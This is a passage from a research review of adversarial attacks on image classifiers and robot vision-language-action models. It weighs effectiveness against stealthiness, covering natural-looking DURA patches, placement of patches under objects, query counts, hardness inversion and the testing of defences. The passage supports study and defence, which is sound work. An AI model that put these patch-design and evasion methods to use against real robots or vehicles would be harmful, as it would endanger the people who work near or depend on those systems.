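Adding more attacks can also change the comparison. Duan and colleagues included PGD with a budget of 16/255, which succeeded on 132 of the 150 photographs (88%) and looked natural 77.3% of the time. PGD also dominates the patch, but neither PGD nor AdvCam dominates the other. The 3.4-point gap in naturalness between them could be due to chance, and the comparison applies only to digital files, since PGD did poorly in the printed tests.

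Wei, Tang and colleagues' table for general image classifiers lists 24 attacks. On effectiveness and stealthiness alone, other attacks dominate both the patch and AdvCam, and only four attacks remain on the frontier. CPAttack dominates the patch because it is equally effective and scores 0.26 instead of 0.24 on stealthiness, a difference of a tenth of a point on the original five-point scale. With 30 raters, such a small difference is weak evidence that CPAttack is stealthier.

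ViewFool displaces AdvCam with scores of 0.92 and 1.00. It searches for viewpoints from which the model makes a mistake and leaves the object unaltered, so there is nothing to notice. However, it is no use to an attacker who wants to alter a road sign and cannot control where cars drive. A frontier is most informative when the same attacker could use every attack on it.

Comparing attacks at a single setting can also mislead, because most attacks can be made stronger or fainter. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, therefore varied the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and drew a curve for each attack. At 16/255, PGD looked cleaner than stronger attacks designed to transfer between models, but it succeeded only about 32% of the time, compared with 96% for the strongest. When the researchers reduced the stronger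 attacks' budgets until those attacks also succeeded about 32% of the time, they scored better than PGD on the stealthiness measures, so PGD had looked stealthy at the shared budget because it was weak.

The curves still depend on how researchers measure stealthiness. At a success rate of about 63%, the CAME attack did slightly better than TESSER on LPIPS (0.156 against 0.162) but worse on NIQE (6.40 against 5.32), which judges the altered image without its original. Lower is better on both measures. Dai and colleagues report nine measures for this reason, but they tested only digital images and did not ask people to judge them. They leave open whether the same advantages would survive printing and photography.

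Curves for the patch and AdvCam would require several versions of each. Researchers could vary the patch's size and disguise, and AdvCam's strength, style and altered area. They would then photograph every printed version under the same conditions and ask the same people to judge its stealthiness in its intended setting. The curves might cross, with AdvCam more effective at high levels of stealthiness and the patch more effective when appearance doesn't matter. In that case neither attack would be better overall, and anyone who ranked them by a single score would be choosing the level of stealthiness for the reader.

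## Why a study may choose one goal

Researchers testing whether a model can fail at all may not need to measure stealthiness, and those studying what people notice may not need to invent a stronger attack. Either choice can be sound if the researchers draw conclusions only about the question they studied.

### Every pattern an attacker could use

The main argument for studying effectiveness alone is that requiring stealth can never make the best possible attack more effective. The requirement rules out any pattern that would make someone suspicious, and it adds no patterns that the attacker couldn't already make and put in place.

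If no pattern in F works more than 1% of the time, no stealthy pattern does either. But a garish pattern outside S might work every time even if no pattern in S works more than 1% of the time. A guarantee about F is therefore more useful to a company than a guarantee about S.

Gilmer and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a defence against a restricted set of changes failed against a wider one. They tested the best available defence for a model that reads handwritten digits, which aimed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. They then changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so that people could still read every digit. The defended model got none of the altered digits right. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. The limit of 0.3 restricts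 the size of a change, not how suspicious it looks, so the experiment is only an analogy for stealthiness.

Whether a study's results cover stealthy examples also depends on what the researchers count as feasible. If they test only garish patches 10 centimetres across, their results do not cover an ordinary-looking coat.

### Whether anyone is watching

The strictest of the five action spaces described earlier requires that no person can tell the altered thing from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker could reasonably want to attack under that restriction, and found no compelling case. Attackers would often benefit from subtlety, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may let them use it for longer. But attackers who cannot make an undetectable change could still make a more visible one or start from a different object.

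For example, a driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras has a reason to keep the number plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car for something else. However, people may review the photographs, so an adversarial plate that fools only the software would gain the driver little. Fake mud would stop both the software and a human reviewer from reading the plate.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that a model should withstand a change to its input whether or not people can see the change. Nobody can check every input to a model that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. If a company uses software to verify faces in millions of images, having staff inspect each image would defeat the purpose of automating the task. Borji adds that errors caused by visible changes matter as much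 as those caused by invisible ones, and may be more common.

This argument relies on examples and has no data on how often people intervene. It is strongest for a system such as unattended face verification, where the attacker may be alone with the camera. It is weaker for a road sign because, although nobody reviews the images that a car's camera takes, thousands of people may pass the sign and any of them could report it.

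A conspicuous patch is also hard to present as a practical threat because, if nobody is watching, the attacker may not need machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone could knock a stop sign over or put a bag over it. Either would work in any light and from any angle, without any expertise. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs, because signs blow over in the wind.

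A conspicuous patch is still useful for research. Covering a sign with a bag tests whether the car can handle a hidden sign, while a patch tests whether the model recognizes a sign in plain view. Some patches also have effects that a bag cannot, such as making a car detect a sign that does not exist.

### When the search fails

The set relation holds for the best pattern in each set, but researchers only have the patterns their software found, so a failed conspicuous attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the best feasible patch would work 95% of the time and the best stealthy patch 60% of the time. If a weak search returns an unrestricted patch that works 20% of the time, the researchers may wrongly conclude that the model is fairly safe from both kinds of patch.

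This problem arose in the simulated street scenes, where an unlimited patch from a poor search did worse than a tightly limited patch from a better one. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result is a sign that the test was incomplete. For example, a model should never do better against an attacker who accepts any wrong label than against one who needs a particular wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues also count 18 published defences that later researchers showed to be less robust than first reported.

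Researchers can use hardness inversion to check an unrestricted attack. They can run a stealthy attack with the same patch size and the same access to the model, and if it does better, the unrestricted search has missed a more effective patch. Even researchers who care only about effectiveness may therefore want to include a stealthy attack.

### Objects that people remove

One reason to pursue stealthiness is that a physical attack has to stay in place. In a test in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when the researchers put a printed patch in the camera's view. The arm carried on when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. Anyone working near the robot could have ended the attack by picking up the patch.

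This can matter a lot if, for example, an attacker is choosing between a conspicuous patch and an ordinary-looking one and has to leave the patch unattended until the target arrives.

| | Conspicuous patch | Ordinary-looking patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works if it is in place | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that it is still in place when the target arrives | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 18% | 27% |
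| Chance that the attack succeeds if there is no observer | 90% | 30% |

The third row is the product of the first two. With observers, the ordinary-looking patch is the better choice, although it fools the model only a third as often. Without observers, both patches stay in place, so the conspicuous one is better. The two patches would be equally good if the conspicuous one had a 30% chance of staying in place.

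The second row depends on how long the patch has to stay in place. Suppose one target passes each day, and someone then removes the conspicuous patch with a probability of 50% and the ordinary-looking one with a probability of 5%. The table gives the average total number of successful attacks.

| Days since the attacker placed the patch | Conspicuous patch | Ordinary-looking patch |
|---|---|---|
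| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 1.80 | 4.71 |

The conspicuous patch is ahead for the first six days, but it is usually gone by then, so its total hardly rises after the first week. It suits an attacker who needs one success on the first day, but not one who wants to cause trouble for a month.

Using a patch for a long time also gives defenders time to respond. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. Defenders will probably collect examples of a patch sooner if people notice it.

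Stealthiness may matter even when no person is present. *Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that people who build defences for robots should not assume that attacks will be conspicuous. Software that looks for strange textures could miss an adversarial picture of a cat. This is plausible, but the paper does not test the attack against such software. It tests whether the attack survives JPEG compression, a reduced range of shades, and added noise. Under the heaviest compression, one robot model still failed 90% of its tasks.

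Patches designed without regard to appearance can also survive compression and blurring. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, simulated robots failed 81.0% of their tasks with the patch in view, 79.2% when the researchers also compressed the images, and 80.2% when they blurred them. So if a natural-looking patch survives compression, that is not evidence that its appearance helps it get past a defence.

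### Matching the goal to the question

The right goal depends on what the researchers want to find out.

| Question | Goal | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can any patch of this size make the model fail? | Effectiveness | The strongest searches available, with no limit on appearance |
| Would the person overseeing the machine notice in time? | Stealthiness | People doing that job, and altered objects that are known to work |
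| How much harm could an object do in a month? | Both | The success rate, and the time until someone removes the object |
| Does this defence work? | Depends on the defence | An attack redesigned with the defence in place |

In the second row, "in time" matters as much as "notice", because a supervisor who spots a strange object only after a robot has dropped a glass is too late to prevent the accident. The test therefore has to record when people react. It also has to give them a realistic task that does not put them on alert.

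The right goal for a study that tests a defence depends on how the defence works. If a company retrains a model to ignore patches, the natural test is the most effective patch researchers can find, whatever it looks like. If the company adds software that searches images for unusual textures, researchers also need patches with ordinary textures, because the software is most likely to miss those. If the defence is a security guard, researchers have to test the patches on people.

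A study may also choose one goal because physical tests take a lot of work. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence on a real robot by running three tasks 100 times each under four conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. Three of those conditions involved a patch, and repeating them with a second, natural-looking patch would have added another 900 runs.

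Tests of stealthiness need human participants, whom the researchers have to recruit, instruct and usually pay. The naturalness ratings for simulated cars, for example, came from 126 people. A robotics laboratory may have a robot arm but no experience running such a study, while a group that studies perception may have the experience but no robot arm.

Studying one goal also makes a result easier to interpret. Suppose researchers invent a new way to make patches transfer between models, and also require the patches to look like flowers. If the patches fail, the cause could be the new method or the flower requirement. Removing the requirement lets the researchers test the method alone. Researchers who study appearance can isolate it by showing people only patterns that have already fooled the model, as Duan and colleagues did.

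### What one goal can support

A successful test of effectiveness shows that the model has a weakness under the conditions tested. An attacker might still be unable to exploit it where people would step in, and other products may not share it, since attacks that transferred well between research models mostly failed on commercial cars. If the attack fails, researchers can conclude only that this search did not find a working pattern.

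Researchers who test only stealthiness can conclude that particular observers did not notice the object during a particular task. They should also say whether the object works, because a pattern that has no effect on any model is not an adversarial example, even if nobody notices it. Showing people a faint version of a pattern and quoting the success rate of a stronger one would also be misleading.

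In either case, readers need some information about the goal that the researchers left aside. For a study of effectiveness, that means:

- a plain statement that the search ignored appearance, or a description of any limits on it
- the size and position of the object, and how long it has to stay there
- who would normally be able to see it
- how often the machine fails with no object present, and with a harmless object of the same size in the same place
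- what the attacker has to know about the model, and how much searching the researchers did

The third item takes only one sentence. A reader learns far more about the likely threat from "The patch stood on a workbench that staff use all day" than from "the patch is unobtrusive".

Gilmer and colleagues similarly say that researchers who present their work as security research should describe at least one real system that the attack applies to, what the attacker starts with, and which changes the attacker may make. If a defence causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, they should also explain why the extra mistakes are acceptable.

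### Patches against robots

Recent attacks on robots are a good test of these standards because different groups have pursued different goals against similar models. Most of the targets are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Researchers usually begin with LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tabletop tasks, and count how often the robot completes the task.

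In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) aimed for transfer. They designed a single patch on a substitute model, OpenVLA, and tested it on other models. They optimized the patch to change OpenVLA's internal features as much as possible, hoping that related features in other models would change too. They also optimized it to draw the model's attention and to make its content conflict with the instruction. Apart from keeping pixel values in the ordinary range, they limited only the patch's area, to about 5% of the image.

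How well the patch transferred depended heavily on the target model. It reduced task success from 98.25% to 5.75% on a model built from OpenVLA, but only from 92% to 86% on π0, which has a different design and different training data. The first model is related to the substitute, so attacking it is less like attacking an unknown robot.

*One Patch, Many Policies*, from November 2026, reports stronger transfer. Its patch is 25 centimetres square and lies under an object the robot must handle. The search maximises the change in the substitute model's internal state just before it chooses a movement. On four models not used in the design, average task success was 96.7% without a patch, 85.5% with a random patch and 37.9% with the better-transferring of two optimised patches.

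Much of the effect depended on the patch's position. π0 completed 26.0% of its tasks with that patch under the object, compared with between 50.5% and 82.5% when it was elsewhere on the table. The attacker can also choose which object to disrupt. When the researchers moved the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failed runs, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

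Position also affects who would notice the attack. A person working beside the robot is likely to look at the object it is about to pick up, and a 25-centimetre square underneath would be hard to miss. This does not matter for a study of transfer, but it does for a claim about a factory or a kitchen, where being noticed could determine whether the attack lasts long enough to have any effect.

The table compares five attacks on robots, including the natural-looking DURA patch from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in August 2026.

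| Source | What the search aims for | Limits on the patch | Measure of effectiveness | Measure of stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A large change in the substitute's features, attention on the patch, conflict with the instruction | Area | Task success | None |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Attention moved away from the named objects, and sharply curving movements | Size and range of pixel values | Task failures and delays | None |
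| Zhang and colleagues | Attention on the patch, altered features, conflict with the instruction | Area | Task success or failure | None |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | A large change in the state that precedes a movement | Size | Task success | None |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | A movement chosen by the attacker | Area, and closeness to the output of an image generator | Task failures, and the share of steps that match the chosen movement | Six image measures |

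Four of the five studies leave appearance out of both the search and the tests, which is reasonable for studies of transfer, limited access or defence. But Lu and colleagues claim slightly more than their evidence supports. They tried several patch sizes and found that average task success on one model fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.75% with one covering 10%. They chose 5%, which they call "relatively compact and unobtrusive". They measured the patch's size but did not test whether people would find it unobtrusive.

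### Printed patches and harmless ones

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* gives the clearest physical result. The attacker sees only the opening frames of a task, has partial access to the model, and must design one patch that works for the rest of the task. The researchers printed an 18-centimetre square patch and fixed it to a rigid support in the robot's workspace, facing an overhead camera. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

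Such large falls are unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers did not repeat the test with a harmless printed square. Simulations in three of the studies show why that matters, because they measured how often OpenVLA failed its LIBERO tasks both with no patch and with an unoptimised patch.

| Source | Failures with no patch | Failures with a harmless patch | Content of the harmless patch |
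|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 23.5% | 28.3% | Random noise |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | 23.5% | 39.5% | An ordinary picture |
| Zhang and colleagues | 23.2% | 49.5% | A printable pattern |

The model failed about equally often without a patch in all three studies, but the harmless patches raised its failure rate by 5 to 26 percentage points. Placement may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues chose positions that did not cover any objects, while Zhang and colleagues placed patches at random, so some probably hid something the robot needed to see.

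On the real robot, success fell by 60 points on one task and 50 on the other. Even if a harmless board had caused 26 points of each fall, the largest effect in the table, most of the first fall and nearly half of the second would remain. This is a rough comparison between a simulator and a real arm, but it suggests that the optimised pattern caused much of the drop. The result supports a claim about the model's weakness, but it does not show how well the attack would work around people, who could easily see a board on a stand and might turn it round or put it away.

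Other physical tests in this group are less informative. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times on a real robot, and the robot failed every time. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports that its printed patches disrupted a real robot, but gives the figures in a supplement. Lu and colleagues and *Hidden in Plain Sight* both use "physical" for patches designed on a model trained with real robot footage but tested in the simulator.

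### A patch that looks like a picture

Like Yan and colleagues' method, DURA uses a diffusion model as its image generator, but it starts with an ordinary picture. The software adds some noise to the picture and then removes it over 200 steps. Before each step, it mixes the altered picture with an unaltered copy at the same stage:

mixture = 0.8 × altered picture + 0.2 × unaltered copy

The generator then removes a little noise from the mixture, and the software shifts the result slightly to make the robot more likely to perform the chosen movement, such as staying still. The generator and the unaltered copy keep the patch close to a realistic picture, while the shifts make it adversarial. The software does this to a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels.

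DURA can calculate the nudges from the model's parameters or estimate them by trying many variations and observing the robot's intended movements. The second method produced the 86.0% failure rate mentioned earlier, in simulated tests on OpenVLA. With the same number of trials, an attack called TMA-NES, which could change the patch's pixels freely, caused failures in only 42.3% of tasks, barely more than a harmless picture did.

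This is a clear case of hardness inversion. An attacker who may use any pixels could use DURA's own patch, so the best unrestricted patch must be at least as good as DURA's. Researchers who had tried only TMA-NES might have concluded that the model was nearly immune to optimised patches when the attacker did not know its parameters. The generator may have helped by steering the search away from the vast number of noise patterns.

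With access to the model's parameters, DURA and the best unrestricted attack both caused a 100% failure rate. DURA's natural appearance therefore did not measurably reduce its effectiveness, but this test could not have detected a small reduction, because both attacks had reached the maximum score. A smaller patch would allow a better comparison. When DURA's patch covered only 2% of the image, robots in one group of tasks failed 77% of the time, so a more effective attack could score higher.

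A count of failures also doesn't show what the robot did. *Hidden in Plain Sight* therefore reports the share of steps in which the robot made the movement the attacker wanted. This averaged 82.0% when the attacker had access to the parameters, 67.3% without access, and 25.0% with no patch. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail could use a cruder method than a patch, such as covering the camera, but that gives no control over what the robot does next.

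The evidence on stealthiness is weaker. The researchers placed eight patches from each method in ten simulated scenes and calculated six scores, including SSIM, the smoothness of the patch and the colour difference along its edge. DURA's patches scored closer to the patch-free scene than those of three earlier attacks. But a blank card would score perfectly for smoothness, and a worker might still wonder why it was there. The paper reports no test with people, so its results support the claim that DURA looks more natural than noise by these measures, but not that someone working beside the robot would leave the patch alone.

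The search could also expose the attacker, a risk that Panebianco and colleagues had raised for black-box attacks in general. Without the model's parameters, DURA by default makes 100 updates of 2,048 trials each, or 204,800 trials per patch. An attacker could run these trials unseen on a private copy of the model, but an attacker who has a copy usually has the parameters too.

### Testing a defence with a patch

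Zhang and colleagues ignored appearance for a different reason. They wanted to test a defence, so they designed a patch to attack the weakness the defence is meant to repair. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects it has to handle. The defence retrains the part of the model that processes images, using the attention pattern of an undisturbed copy as a guide.

On a real robot, the patch reduced average success over three tasks from 72% to 23%. With the defence, the robot succeeded 65% of the time despite the patch, compared with 40.7% for an earlier defence. In the simulator, the researchers also redesigned the patch to attack the defended model. That model failed 28.6% of its tasks, slightly more than the 23.5% it failed with no patch, whereas the undefended model had failed every task.

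Redesigning the patch tests the defence much more rigorously than reusing the old one. But the new patch had the same objective as the old one, and the defence specifically corrects the kind of distraction that this objective produces, so a patch designed with a different objective might do better. The researchers also tried three earlier optimised patches, but they do not describe any of them as designed to look natural.

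The experiments cover only the patches that a few searches found. If the defence could stop every patch of that size, it would also stop DURA's, and testing a natural-looking patch would be unnecessary. But DURA's search had already found a patch that worked where an unrestricted search had almost completely failed, so running it against the defended model would be a useful further test, even for researchers who don't care how the patch looks.
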